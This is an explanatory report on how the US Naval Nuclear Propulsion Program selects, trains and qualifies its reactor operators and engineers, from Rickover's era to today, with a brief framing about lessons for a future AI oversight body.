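# How the US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program sustains its expertise, and whether an AI oversight body could copy it

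## What the Program is and what it has to keep alive

The US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (the Program) designs, builds, operates, repairs and disposes of the reactors that power the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It began in 1948 and includes a headquarters in Washington, design laboratories, schools, shipyards, equipment suppliers and the crews at sea. The headquarters, known as Naval Reactors, is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy and has a single director, currently Admiral William Houston. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, every submarine in the Navy has one reactor and every aircraft carrier has two. All other Navy ships burn petroleum fuel.

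### How the reactor drives the ship

Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and give off heat. Pumps push water through the core in a sealed loop, at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling, which is why engineers call the machine a pressurized-water reactor. Duncan explains in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that the water controls the core's temperature, carries the heat away, and slows down the neutrons that split further atoms. The reaction would stop if the water didn't slow them.

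The water also becomes radioactive as it passes through the core, so it never reaches the turbines. It flows through a steam generator, where it heats a separate loop of water across a watertight boundary. The water in this second loop boils, and the steam turns the turbines that drive the propellers and electrical generators. The steam then condenses, and the water returns to the steam generator.

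Nothing in this cycle needs air, so a submarine can stay down for about as long as its food lasts. But the crew is isolated while submerged. Under the Arctic ice, for example, a submarine that needs to communicate must first find a thin patch and break through it. The crew also depends on the reactor for air, water, heat and propulsion, so they cannot simply shut it down and wait for a specialist. The Program's official overview (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025) describes plants built for trained Navy crews to run without scientists or engineers aboard.

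Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Program's laboratories ashore answer technical questions from ships throughout their service lives, which for a carrier means more than 50 years. But getting an answer requires a radio link and someone to work it out, so for the first minutes or hours of a fault the crew has only what it already knows. The designers try to reduce what the crew must handle alone. The Program describes its reactors as small, relatively uncomplicated and able to stay stable through sudden changes without immediate action by an operator. This is the Program's account of its own reactors, but it is consistent with the people it recruits. An enlisted operator may arrive with a high school diploma and learn everything about nuclear power from the Program.

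### From Oak Ridge to Nautilus

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy wanted a reactor for submarines but had almost nobody who understood reactors, so it sent a few officers and civilians to learn at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the main sites of the wartime bomb project. Captain Hyman Rickover arrived in June and, in Duncan's telling, placed himself in charge of the naval officers there. He was a 46-year-old electrical engineer who had run the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships through the war. That section had grown from 23 people in 1938 to 343 in May 1945, partly because Rickover talked contractors into lending him their brightest young engineers. He later drew some of the best of them into nuclear work.

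Duncan needs to be read with some care because he, a historian on the Commission's staff, worked for years in Rickover's own office, with full access to the files, and came to think him a great man. But Rickover agreed not to see the manuscript until Duncan had finished it, and he died before then.

The law awkwardly gave reactors to the Commission and ships to the Navy, so Rickover held a post in each. He took over the Navy's new Nuclear Power Branch in August 1948 and joined the Commission's reactor division early in 1949, and one staff served both agencies. By late 1957 his Washington office had 126 people. Duncan remarks that nobody could easily tell civilians from officers, or who paid whom, and that it made no difference. Rickover's two rules for them were that engineering, not science, would dominate the project and that his own engineers, not the contractors, would make the technical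 decisions.

Westinghouse developed a pressurized-water reactor at the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, while General Electric developed one cooled by liquid metal at the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York. The Program built a prototype of each, meaning a complete working plant on land. The Westinghouse prototype stood in the Idaho desert inside a submarine hull, with 300,000 gallons of water around it in place of the sea. It first sustained a chain reaction on 30 March 1953, and that June it began a 96-hour run at full power, long enough to take a submarine across the Atlantic.

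The first crew of the submarine *Nautilus* reported to Bettis for training in July 1952, eight months before the prototype of its reactor first ran. *Nautilus* put to sea on 17 January 1955. *Seawolf*, which had a liquid-metal reactor, followed in 1957. That reactor ran satisfactorily for almost two years, but the Navy then replaced it with a pressurized-water reactor and has used that type in every nuclear warship since.

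The project nearly lost its leader before it had a ship. The Navy passed Rickover over for promotion to rear admiral in July 1951 and again in July 1952, and its rules would have required him to retire in 1953. The press took his side, the Senate held up the Navy's list of new admirals, and a special selection board met. Rickover got his promotion in July 1953. In its fifth year, the project depended on one officer and his friends in Congress. He stayed until 1982, when the Secretary of the Navy forced him out after more than 33 years. (Edward Beach, the retired submarine captain who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, gives the figure as 36, presumably counting from Oak Ridge.) Seven directors have followed him.

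### Who works for whom

The Program's work is divided among several employers. Government engineers make the main technical decisions, company staff do much of the design work and the manufacturing, and Navy crews operate the reactors.

| Part | What its people do | Who employs them |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors (headquarters and field offices) | Make all major technical decisions, set standards, monitor the work | The Navy and the Department of Energy |
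| Naval Nuclear Laboratory: Bettis, Knolls, the Kesselring Site in New York and the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho | Design and test reactors, run a prototype, examine spent fuel | Fluor Marine Propulsion, a contractor, on government-owned sites |
| Component procurement | Order major plant components and check their quality | Bechtel Plant Machinery, a contractor |
| Equipment suppliers | Make those components | Private companies |
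| Electric Boat and Newport News shipyards | Build all the nuclear-powered ships | General Dynamics and Huntington Ingalls |
| Norfolk, Pearl Harbor, Portsmouth and Puget Sound shipyards | Overhaul, repair, refuel and retire ships | The Navy |
| Schools and training reactors | Teach operators in Charleston, South Carolina, and at Kesselring | Mainly the Navy |
| Ships | Operate and maintain the reactors | The Navy |

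Bettis and Knolls together have nearly 8,000 staff and the six shipyards about 70,000, while the Program describes its headquarters only as small. Most of the people whose knowledge Naval Reactors relies on therefore work for other employers. To keep control of the work, headquarters stations its own engineers at the laboratories, prototypes, shipyards and main contractors to monitor what happens there and report back.

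The contractors that run the Program's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, also change. Westinghouse and General Electric ran them in Rickover's day, and Fluor runs both now. The Program still develops its reactors there, and engineers can stay when the contractor changes.

The money also comes from both the Department of Energy and the Navy, which pays for the ships out of its own budget. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the civilian side of the budget at $2.134 billion for fiscal year 2026 and requests $2.394 billion for 2027, about 12% more.

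### How big it is

As of December 2024, the Program reported 97 reactors in operation, more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operated for one year is one reactor-year) and more than 177 million miles steamed. By April 2026 the mileage had passed 179 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The Program has trained and qualified over 158,000 operators since the 1950s. At the end of 2024 the fleet had 11 carriers and 66 to 68 submarines, depending on which page of the overview is used for the count. These ships account for about 90 of the reactors, and the training plants presumably account for some of the rest.

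These counts come from the Program itself, and its staff write much of the public record. For instance, Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), working inside the Program, prepared its latest environmental report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, for the director's approval. The overview is an annual report, but it has not appeared every year. The Naval Reactors Historical Association, an alumni group, notes in its catalog entry for the *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025) that no edition came out from 2021 through 2024.

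An older edition that Naval Reactors issued under Admiral John Richardson, director from 2012 to 2015, also listed 97 reactors, with over 6,500 reactor-years of operation. The 2020 edition listed 98 reactors and over 7,100 reactor-years. The number of reactors has hardly changed in a decade. Reactor counts don't measure staffing, but the steady number suggests that most of the operators who entered training in those years were replacing people who had left.

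### Expertise leaves with people

Every organization that depends on expert staff has this problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 posts each need a qualified person and people hold them for five years on average. The organization must then qualify 200 newcomers a year to keep the posts filled. If a quarter of trainees fail, it must start training about 267 a year, early enough for them to finish before the posts become vacant. Even with every post filled, the organization can lose expertise, because the newcomers have no experience and the people they replace had five years on average.

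Sustaining the Program's expertise is harder because its ships serve for so long. The Navy plans on 33 years for a *Virginia*-class attack submarine, more than 40 for the new *Columbia*-class missile submarine and about 50 for a carrier. Many of the people who design a carrier's reactor will have retired before the ship leaves service.

Demand is also growing. Under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Washington plans to sell Australia at least three *Virginia*-class submarines from the early 2030s, and the Program is to train Australian sailors and technical staff to run and support them. The Navy has since decided to put reactors in its planned *Trump*-class battleships, according to TWZ's *Nuclear Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's Largest Mistakes* (2026). Carriers have been the Navy's only nuclear-powered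 surface warships since it retired its nuclear cruisers after the Cold War.

An AI oversight body, meaning an institution that inspects, tests or licenses the most capable AI systems over decades, would face the same problem. Whether the Program's methods would help depends partly on which kind of expertise is at risk, because operating skill, design knowledge and standards of conduct are lost in different ways.

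**Operating skill** is the crews' ability to run the plant and deal with faults. It is lost fastest, because sailors constantly change ships and leave the Navy, but it is also the easiest of the three to renew. The Program has working reactors to practice on, its courses repeat, and operators who join a new ship must qualify again before they stand watch there. The weak point is the supply of training reactors. Houston told the senators that the Kesselring prototype had only recently resumed training students after a multiyear refueling overhaul.

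**Design knowledge** covers how to build, refuel and modify a plant, and why earlier engineers made the choices they did. It is hard to keep alive because engineers get little practice. Work on the *Columbia* class began in fiscal year 2010, and the first boat should start patrols in 2031. An engineer who joined that project at 25 will be 46 by then, and may work on only one or two new designs from start to finish in a career. The laboratories do get one regular test of their judgment when specialists in Idaho examine used reactor cores and compare their performance with the designers' predictions.

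A recent case shows that such knowledge can remain usable after a long gap. The Program refueled two *Los Angeles*-class submarines, *Cheyenne* and *Hampton*, after nearly 15 years without refueling any boat of that class, using cores that had been in storage for decades. According to a Navy release on DVIDS, *Adm. Houston Visits PNSY, Recognizes Team Excellence*, the *Hampton* refueling was nearly four weeks ahead of schedule, and the team included workers from two shipyards. Houston, who was asking Congress for money at the time, credited expertise that spans several generations of staff under what he called a "career-for-life model". Neither he nor the Navy's press office explained how the Program had kept the knowledge in the meantime. Older staff could have remembered it, written procedures could have preserved it, or workers could have kept it up by refueling other classes of ship.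 The difference matters to anyone hoping to copy the Program, because procedures cost much less to keep than people.

**Standards of conduct** are the habits that make people follow a procedure even after doing it a thousand times, report their own mistakes and refuse work that falls slightly short. An organization can lose these habits without losing any employees, and it will not detect the loss by checking certificates or counting staff. Duncan says his subject is how the Program maintained its standards against "the erosion of familiarity". Familiarity grows with experience, so the long careers that protect design knowledge may also weaken standards.

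Beach's account of how Rickover enforced standards is less flattering than Duncan's. Beach describes constant inspection, punishing overtime, weekly private reports from field representatives whom others called "Rickover's spies", and finished installations ripped out on suspicion of a defect. He thought the results superb and the methods coercive, and doubted that anyone else could have done it so well. If he was right about that, the Program's standards should have suffered after Rickover left in 1982.

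## Selecting recruits

Rickover interviewed every officer and headquarters engineer himself when deciding who could join the Program. The director of Naval Reactors still interviews each officer candidate and makes the decision. The Program selects enlisted recruits on test scores and school records instead.

### Entry standards

Applicants to enlist in the armed forces take a set of aptitude tests called the ASVAB, and the Navy adds up four of the scores. According to the U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Ratings Overview*, a recruit for the reactor specialties needs a total above 252. The four scores are arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, and either electronics and general science or verbal and mechanical. Each test is scaled so that a typical young American scores about 50, and a total of 252 requires an average of 63. Applicants with totals of 236 to 252 can qualify by taking the Navy Advanced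 Programs Test, which lasts two hours according to the unofficial guide NavyCS's *Supplementary Test for the Nuclear Field (NF) Program*. They must score at least 55 on it, and that score plus their ASVAB total must exceed 290.

Recruits also need a year of algebra and a high school diploma, although the Navy's personnel rules, *Advanced Electronics Field, Advanced Technical Field, and Nuclear Field Programs* (2022), allow an equivalency certificate instead of the diploma. The rules require US citizenship, eligibility for a security clearance and six years of active service. They bar applicants with a disciplinary record unless a central office in Washington waives a minor offense. People with more than ten years of earlier military service are also barred, but they can apply to transfer into the same jobs.

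Officers come from the Naval Academy, from reserve officer training (ROTC) at universities, and from a program for other college students. For this last group, the U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100A* (2025) sets these standards:

- US citizenship, and an age of at least 19 and under 29 on becoming an officer (the Navy can stretch this to 31);
- a bachelor's degree, or full-time study within three and a half years of finishing one;
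- a year of calculus and a year of calculus-based physics, with grades of C or better and at least one term of each in a classroom.

The rules name no required major. Only the director can waive the calculus and physics requirements.

The minimum grade is a C, but successful applicants probably do better. A recruiting advert, Handshake's *Navy Nuclear Officer Careers*, says competitive candidates have a grade average above 3.0, preferably in a technical subject. Another, WayUp's *Nuclear Propulsion Officer Candidate Program*, requires at least a B in technical courses for future instructors and headquarters engineers, and at least a C for future ships' officers. Rickover used class rank instead, and generally wanted ships' officers from the top half of their class and engineering specialists from the top tenth. Class rank can't be converted precisely to grades, so these figures can't show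 whether academic standards have changed.

### Three interviews and a decision

Most of what outsiders know about the interviews comes from people who worked for the Program. Krahn, a former headquarters engineer who wanted the Department of Energy to learn from the system, described it in *Naval Reactors (NR)*. About a decade after Rickover left, his deputy manager from 1960 to 1963 described the earlier years in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

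A candidate who passes the paper screening goes to headquarters for separate interviews with three senior staff members. In Rickover's time each interview lasted about 20 minutes and, according to Duncan, the interviewer had to borrow someone else's office so that phone calls wouldn't interrupt. The interviewers come from different divisions and have the candidate's grades and class standing in front of them. They may ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. They also ask about hobbies and world affairs, because the Program doesn't want people who know only their textbooks.

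Naval Reactors gives the interviewers no set questions and no formal criteria. They judge whether the person could do the job, on a ship or at headquarters. Krahn lists eight attributes they look for and ranks intelligence, forcefulness and common sense highest. The deputy recalled that interviewers worked hardest at finding out whether good grades came from effort, a good memory or an ability to reason. They cared about reasoning because an operator in an unusual emergency has to think through what to do. They also looked for persistence and for commitment to the Navy, since civilian nuclear companies were keen to hire officers whom the Program had trained at great expense.

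The three interviewers each wrote an assessment alone. Rickover didn't allow them to compare notes until the deputy had collected the assessments and passed them to him. Rickover then saw the candidate himself and decided whether to accept him.

### What Rickover did in the room

The three interviewers had already checked what the candidate knew, so Rickover concentrated on how he responded to pressure. Duncan says Rickover wanted to see whether the candidate could grasp an unexpected situation, think quickly and answer directly. He might ask about class standing or hours of study, or whether the candidate was engaged and who had proposed. A candidate who said "No excuse, sir" when asked why his grades were low got a tirade, because he hadn't answered the question. Rickover would have preferred him to admit to laziness. He sent people who clung to an illogical answer to another room to think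 again, and a few went through three or four sessions. Duncan estimates that about half the interviews were rough. As complaints spread, Rickover had another officer sit in as a witness, to protect himself against self-serving stories from people he had turned down.

Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* repeats two wilder stories about the interviews. In one, Rickover seated candidates in a chair with shortened front legs. In the other, he told a keen hiker to bring proof by the next morning that he had climbed "Goat Mountain", which turned out to be a structure for goats in a zoo. Yang gives no source for either story, and neither appears in Duncan's or the deputy's description of the interviews. They could still be true. Even Beach, who admired Rickover and had known him since the 1940s, called the interviews legendary for their invective and unfairness.

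In one of the deputy's own examples, he and two colleagues approved a young officer who seemed devoted to the Navy. Rickover found out that the man spent his weekends in Boston selling stocks and bonds, and scolded the deputy and both colleagues for missing it.

In another case the Navy nominated an air group commander to train as second-in-command of the nuclear carrier *Enterprise*. His performance reports were all outstanding, but all three interviewers thought him dull and unimaginative. The deputy also found that he had never qualified to take charge of a ship's deck watch. Rickover objected, and the Navy withdrew the nomination. The deputy then telephoned the commanding officer who had written one of the reports. That officer admitted he had seen too little of the man, hadn't thought much of what he saw, and hadn't felt justified in spoiling a good record.

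The interviewers found something here that the paperwork didn't show. But the deputy chose these cases himself, and he was defending the system. He doesn't say how many people the interviewers misjudged.

### From experienced hires to new graduates

The Program started with experienced people. The officers of *Nautilus* were experienced submariners with college degrees. For headquarters, Rickover recruited engineering officers from the Navy and civilians from the national laboratories and other government technology programs. According to Krahn, the first round of recruits was uneven because the screening was weak, and some of them had to leave. From 1949, Rickover sent the engineering officers he chose to a graduate course in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

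By 1960 the fleet had outgrown this supply, especially once the Navy began building submarines to carry the Polaris missile. Headquarters also had trouble keeping its engineering officers, because the Navy moved them to a new job every three or four years and expected a varied record from anyone it promoted. Rickover thought nobody could master nuclear work that quickly, so he won extensions for his officers, but staying longer ruined their chances of promotion. Some resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians, and others left the Program.

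Rickover filled the gap with graduates. In 1957 he asked the ROTC professors at the best universities to recommend their top students, and he chose 19 or 20 of about two dozen. The Program then opened posts on ships to new graduates as well, starting with those from the Naval Academy. They did so well that by the mid-1960s the Program had stopped recruiting officers from other naval duties. Krahn quotes the policy as "get 'em young and train 'em right". Carrier captains still joined in mid-career because they had to be aviators.

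Headquarters was just as strict. Duncan mentions only three exceptions: a physicist who had already worked on the Program for a contractor, a lawyer who came for one complicated case, and a combat veteran from the State Department. Even the general mathematics teachers at Nuclear Power School were recent graduates whom Rickover had interviewed.

Part of the reason was that Rickover doubted experienced people could change their habits. He was convinced that most officers who had commanded diesel submarines in the Second World War could not adapt to nuclear technology. Krahn argues more broadly that an organization with strong technical staff does better to train their replacements itself than to hire senior people from elsewhere. This only works once the organization has those staff. The Program hired experienced people for more than a decade before it stopped, and a new organization that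 copied only the later policy would have nobody to teach its recruits.

### How well such interviews predict performance

None of these insiders compares interview ratings with the recruits' later performance. The closest available test comes from research on hiring in general. Psychologists measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A method with a validity of 0 predicts no better than drawing lots, and one with a validity of 1 would predict perfectly. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer chooses what to ask and how to judge the answers.

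Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, revised decades of estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance. Researchers usually have performance records only for people who were hired, whose scores tend to vary less than those of all applicants. This makes a method look less predictive than it is, so earlier researchers adjusted their figures upward. Sackett and colleagues argue that these adjustments were far too large. The revised average validity is .42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method in the study, and .19 for unstructured interviews, compared with .51 and .38 in an influential earlier summary.

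Suppose an employer hires the half of its applicants who interview best. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, about 64% of those hired will perform better than the average applicant when the interview's validity is .42, and about 56% will when it is .19. Choosing at random would give 50%.

The Program's interviews count as unstructured because they have no set questions or formal criteria. Unstructured interviews generally don't predict performance well, but there are several reasons, some stronger than others, to think the Program's do better than average.

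One is their technical content. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the new estimates, points out that an interview is only a way of asking questions and can measure almost any skill or kind of knowledge. An engineer who watches a candidate work through a calculus problem is giving a short oral exam. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which pooled results for 86,311 people, found that validity depends on both what the interview covers and how the interviewer runs it.

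Having three interviewers write their assessments separately also helps a little, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If each interviewer's ratings had a validity of .19 and any two interviewers' ratings correlated at .5, averaging all three would raise the validity to only about .23.

The academic screening limits the harm from an interviewer's mistake, because nearly everyone who reaches headquarters can probably do the coursework. Candidates with similar grades can still differ a good deal in forcefulness or common sense. Sackett and colleagues calculate that selecting people on one measure barely narrows their range on another if the two correlate at .5 or less, unless the employer takes only a tiny fraction of applicants.

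One weakness of the interviews is that the interviewers can see the candidates' grades. *Revisiting Interview–Cognitive Ability Relationships* (Berry, Sackett and Landers, 2007) found a weaker link between interview ratings and ability tests than earlier reviews had, partly because it excluded studies in which interviewers might have known the test scores. An interviewer who knows a candidate came top of the class may give a higher rating for that reason, in which case the interview adds less information than it seems to.

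Rickover also got some feedback on his selections. He had to approve every officer dropped from training, and he studied the record first. Krahn says this let the director know how and why the person, or the system, had failed. Most employers never make the person who hired someone look at the failure so closely. But Rickover couldn't learn how the people he rejected would have done, and Beach thought they were top caliber too.

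Krahn argues that officers failed less often than enlisted students because of the interviews. But the officers had also studied calculus and physics at college, so the comparison doesn't show that the interviews were the cause. A fair test would require admitting some candidates whom the interviewers had rejected and following their progress, which a reactor program would understandably be reluctant to do.

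The final interview may have been valuable for reasons other than prediction. Rickover usually accepted the candidates his staff favored, and the deputy admits that one could conclude the staff might as well have decided. But the deputy argues that Rickover's involvement showed everyone that people came first, and kept the interviewers honest because they knew he was judging them too. This is plausible, and it would justify a director spending time on interviews even if the staff were just as good at picking people.

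### What the method costs

An engineering officer whom Rickover rejected could carry on with his career unharmed, but a rejected submariner could expect never to command a nuclear submarine. Many officers objected to one man having this power, particularly an engineer who had never commanded a submarine himself. Beach said that the interviews hardly touched on nuclear engineering, and concluded that they were meant to establish Rickover's dominance. According to Duncan, earlier interviewers had covered the technical questions, which answers part of Beach's criticism but not the complaint about unfairness. When Rickover was in doubt, he sometimes asked a trusted senior engineer for another opinion, but none of the accounts describes a way for a candidate to appeal.

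The method also favors people who are young, good at mathematics and quick to answer an intimidating superior. It could easily miss people who think slowly but well, and by design it excludes senior engineers who have seen how other organizations work. Rickover was, however, more lenient than many of his interviewers toward candidates who had overcome hardship, and he preferred a steadily improving record to a declining one.

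Relying on one person also creates a practical limit. When several hundred midshipmen came from the Naval Academy, Rickover's sessions could run past midnight and begin again the next morning. His selection method was also perhaps the most serious issue in 1963, when the Navy was deciding whether to let him stay on. He kept the power to select officers largely because he answered to the Atomic Energy Commission for the safety of the prototypes, and every officer had to train on one before going to a nuclear ship. Today the U.S. Navy's rules give the decision to whoever is director, so the Program still depends heavily on one person's judgment.

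Figures on volunteer shortages are scarce. The number of MIT naval engineering students who volunteered dropped sharply around 1960, and the supply of qualified ROTC candidates shrank later when some of the better universities closed their ROTC units. Duncan says that enough headquarters engineers stayed to keep the organization going but that Rickover never had any to spare. He still refused to draft anyone into headquarters. Good candidates who hadn't volunteered got a special briefing and a chance to change their minds.

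The Navy now works hard to attract students. According to its recruiting site, they can earn a full-time salary while they finish their degrees, and candidates on active duty can rise one pay grade by referring someone else who gets in. Undergraduates can apply up to two and a half years before graduation according to adverts on Handshake and WayUp, but up to three and a half years before under the 2025 rules. If the adverts reflect older rules, the Navy has started signing students up a year earlier. This suggests that it has to compete for applicants, though it doesn't show how many places go unfilled.

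## Training and qualifying reactor operators

An enlisted recruit trains for about 20 months before joining a ship, and an officer for about 12, according to a briefing by Joint Base Charleston, the South Carolina base that houses the Program's main schools. Both recruits and officers learn theory in a classroom, practice on a working reactor, and then qualify again on their first ship.

| Stage | Enlisted recruit | Officer |
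|---|---|---|
| "A" School | 12 to 18 weeks on one trade | Does not attend |
| Nuclear Power School | 24 weeks of theory | 24 weeks of theory, in more depth |
| Prototype or moored training ship | 24 weeks, learning every post in one trade | 24 weeks, learning every post in the plant |
| First ship | Qualifies again | Qualifies again |

The enlisted courses total 60 to 66 weeks, or about 15 months. Boot camp and waiting for the next class presumably take up the other five months.

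### In the classroom

The Program trains enlisted recruits as electronics technicians, the trade that supplies operators for the reactor control panel, and as electricians, mechanics and laboratory technicians. At "A" School, future electronics technicians get a preparatory course in mathematics and hands-on work in equipment laboratories. Two new classes start every week, and the school has about 1,100 students at any time, with one adviser for every 25.

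Nuclear Power School comes next. Its first class, in January 1956, had six officers and 14 enlisted students, according to the U.S. Navy's *CNO, MCPON Visit Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston* (2026). A class of about 400 now starts every eight weeks, which makes about 2,600 students a year. The base's briefing also lists about 2,600 graduates a year, so these rounded figures don't show how many students fail.

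Enlisted students study thermodynamics, reactor principles and radiation at what the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program calls first-year college level. Officers study the same subjects in more depth, along with electrical engineering and reactor dynamics (how a reactor's power changes over time). Krahn also lists metallurgy, corrosion and radiation shielding. The Program describes the officers' course as graduate-level. That is its own rating, but it also reports that many colleges give credit for its training and experience, up to 77 credit hours. A bachelor's degree usually takes about 120.

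Naval Education and Training Command's *Mission, Functions, and Tasks of Naval Nuclear Power Training Command* (2023) requires the school to give students "numerous examinations and interviews" before they go on to a reactor. The order also requires the school to keep examining its instructors. According to a motto Krahn recalls on display there, the smartest students would have to work as hard as the ones struggling to pass.

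### Earning a watchstation

Recruits and officers then train on a working reactor for 24 weeks. Most train in Charleston on two moored ships, *La Jolla* and *San Francisco*. The Navy removed the ships' combat systems and added safety equipment. Other students go to the prototype at the Kesselring Site in New York. Students in Charleston work rotating shifts for roughly 60 hours a week, or about 1,500 hours over six months.

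Idaho National Laboratory's *Cores and Competencies*, a chapter of the laboratory's own history, describes how students earned a watchstation at the *Nautilus* prototype. A student studied one system until he felt he understood it, then found an instructor to examine him. If he passed, the instructor signed his checklist. As the signatures built up, he began standing watch at one of the stations in the hull, beside a more experienced operator. Later he took charge of the station himself, then started learning the next one. By the end, the students had started the reactor, taken it to full power, shut it down and repaired it.

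Krahn describes much the same system decades later, with written and oral examinations and emergency drills. The Navy calls the emergencies "casualties", meaning equipment failures and accidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. Students have to handle them in drills as well as explain them on paper.

Oral examinations (sailors call them boards when several examiners sit together) are useful because the examiner can keep asking why. For example, an examiner might ask what the reactor does when the ship speeds up. The correct answer is that its power rises without anyone touching the reactor controls, and a student could simply memorize that. So the examiner asks for the reason:

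1. The turbines draw more steam, which takes more heat out of the water in the sealed loop.
2. The water returns to the core colder, and therefore denser.
3. Denser water slows neutrons down more effectively, so more atoms split.
4. Power rises until it matches the demand for steam.

The examiner might then ask what would happen if a fault suddenly sent cold water into the core when nobody wanted more power. The student would need to understand the four steps, not just remember the first answer, to work out that power would rise anyway and that this could be dangerous.

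Follow-up questions also make cheating harder, and the Navy has caught operators cheating on written exams. But oral exam results depend partly on the examiner, because some are stricter than others, and a tired instructor could sign off on a student who does not quite know the material.

### Why operators learn the reasons

Good written procedures are enough to run a reactor most of the time, but Krahn argues for teaching operators the reasons behind them to prepare for situations that require understanding the plant. A submarine may have to keep radio silence, so its crew can't always call for help. If the plant goes outside its normal limits, the operators have to know how to bring it back and what damage it may have suffered. In combat, they may also need to know how far they can safely push it.

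Teaching operators how the plant works creates a risk that they will start changing the procedures to improve them. Krahn's answer, in effect, is to teach each step of a procedure together with the reason for it, so operators should know what they would be giving up if they skipped it.

The same thinking explains why officers learn the enlisted posts. An enlisted recruit qualifies on each station in one trade, while an officer trains on all the enlisted stations before qualifying as Engineering Officer of the Watch, who supervises the whole propulsion plant during a watch. Krahn says the Program expects its officers to know as much about operating the plant as the most senior enlisted sailors, and expects the captain, the second-in-command and the chief engineer to know more than anyone else aboard. These officers have to make the right decision immediately in an emergency. An officer who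 has worked at the control panel is also more likely to notice when a report from it doesn't make sense.

This is a lot for an officer to learn in 24 weeks, and nobody would expect a newly qualified lieutenant to match an electrician with ten years at sea. The Program also expects enlisted operators to have deep knowledge. According to the Idaho laboratory's history, an admiral who toured the *Nautilus* prototype had lunch with his guides and took them for college physicists. He later learned that they were enlisted men.

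### How many get through

Krahn (1996) reported that roughly 10% of students failed academically. Better figures for enlisted recruits come from *Gender Differences in Post-Bootcamp, Pre-Fleet Losses* (2018), by Geraghty, Parcell and colleagues at CNA, a research organization outside the Program. They followed everyone who enlisted for nuclear work from 1995 to 2014.

| Recruits, by year of joining | Left during boot camp | Left the Navy later in training | Reached the fleet in another job | Reached the fleet in a nuclear job |
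|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1995–1999 | 9% | 13% | 26% | 48% |
| Men, 2010–2014 | 7% | 9% | 18% | 65% |
| Women, 1995–1999 | 11% | 27% | 21% | 36% |
| Women, 2010–2014 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 56% |

At about the time Krahn was writing, fewer than half of the recruits who had enlisted for nuclear work reached the fleet in a nuclear job. His 10% figure is consistent with this because it covers only academic failures, but anyone who used it to plan a similar training system would badly underestimate how many recruits the system needed. Even among the 2010–2014 recruits, only about 64% of men and women combined did so, meaning the Navy had to enlist about 1,550 people for every 1,000 nuclear operators it sent to the fleet.

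Many of these losses probably had little to do with ability. Geraghty and colleagues found that, across the Navy's most technical fields, women who left after boot camp were more often recorded as leaving for health or family reasons, and men for behavior. Women left at a higher rate than men even after the researchers adjusted for test scores. According to the Idaho laboratory's history, trainees at the *Nautilus* prototype usually failed because they lacked initiative, and the Program gave few second chances. It reportedly dismissed a few sailors for swimming in a cooling-water pond, which was forbidden.

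If that is right, then demanding higher test scores from enlisted applicants wouldn't prevent many of the losses. The Program is well placed to check, because the school's instructions require it to track academic and nonacademic losses in a database. The Navy still keeps many of the people who drop out. The school has to move eligible sailors into other jobs quickly, and it can give submarine volunteers priority for other submarine work.

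### From the first ship to command

Graduates must qualify again on their first ship partly because its plant may differ from the one they trained on. The moored training ships are *Los Angeles*-class submarines, and a graduate may go to a newer submarine or an aircraft carrier.

Requalifying also gives the Program a second assessment of each graduate, from people who didn't teach them. The ship's crew have good reason to be strict because they will depend on the newcomer's work, but when they are short of people they also have a reason to be lenient, since each new watchstander lets the others sleep more. Lectures and casualty drills continue after qualification, and operators must pass further tests for more demanding posts.

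An officer who wants to run a ship's engineering department must later pass written and oral examinations at headquarters. The Program now requires all its officers to pass this Engineer examination. Testing at headquarters takes the decision away from the officer's own captain, who may like the officer or badly need an engineer. It also lets headquarters compare officers from different ships.

An officer chosen to command a nuclear-powered ship returns to headquarters for a three-month course. Senior engineers there teach reactor design and physics, thermodynamics, metallurgy and welding, radiation control, shielding, chemistry and operating principles. The examinations are more comprehensive than those for engineers, and the director personally decides who passes. Future seconds-in-command of aircraft carriers, who come from aviation, first attend Nuclear Power School.

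Krahn says officers have a limited time to pass each stage. The Program tries hard to help those who struggle, but an officer who still can't qualify has to leave and can never come back. Enlisted operators can fail at later stages too. By testing people before each promotion and removing those who fail, the Program tries to prevent them from rising to a job they can't do and staying in it, as happens in many organizations.

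To keep up standards, the Program permanently removes officers who fail to qualify for a job they haven't yet held. It then loses their years of experience at sea and everything it spent on them. Officers who know that failure is permanent may also be reluctant to admit what they don't understand. Krahn thinks the results justify the policy, but he doesn't say how many officers it removes.

### Where the teachers come from

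The crews of *Nautilus* and *Seawolf* learned mainly from staff at the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, because the Navy had no experienced nuclear operators to teach them. Today most instructors have served on nuclear ships. A new organization would have to start as the Program did, by borrowing teachers from the organizations that build the technology.

Navy Personnel Command's *Naval Nuclear Power Program Training Activities* (2018) makes teaching the top priority among shore jobs for nuclear sailors. Instructors who come from the fleet need a superior record at sea and a competitive class standing from their student days. Naval Reactors screens them, and those who teach at Nuclear Power School or on the training reactors get four months of extra training. This takes some of the best operators away from the ships, but those assigned to a training reactor can keep up their skills and qualify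 there as supervisors before going back to sea.

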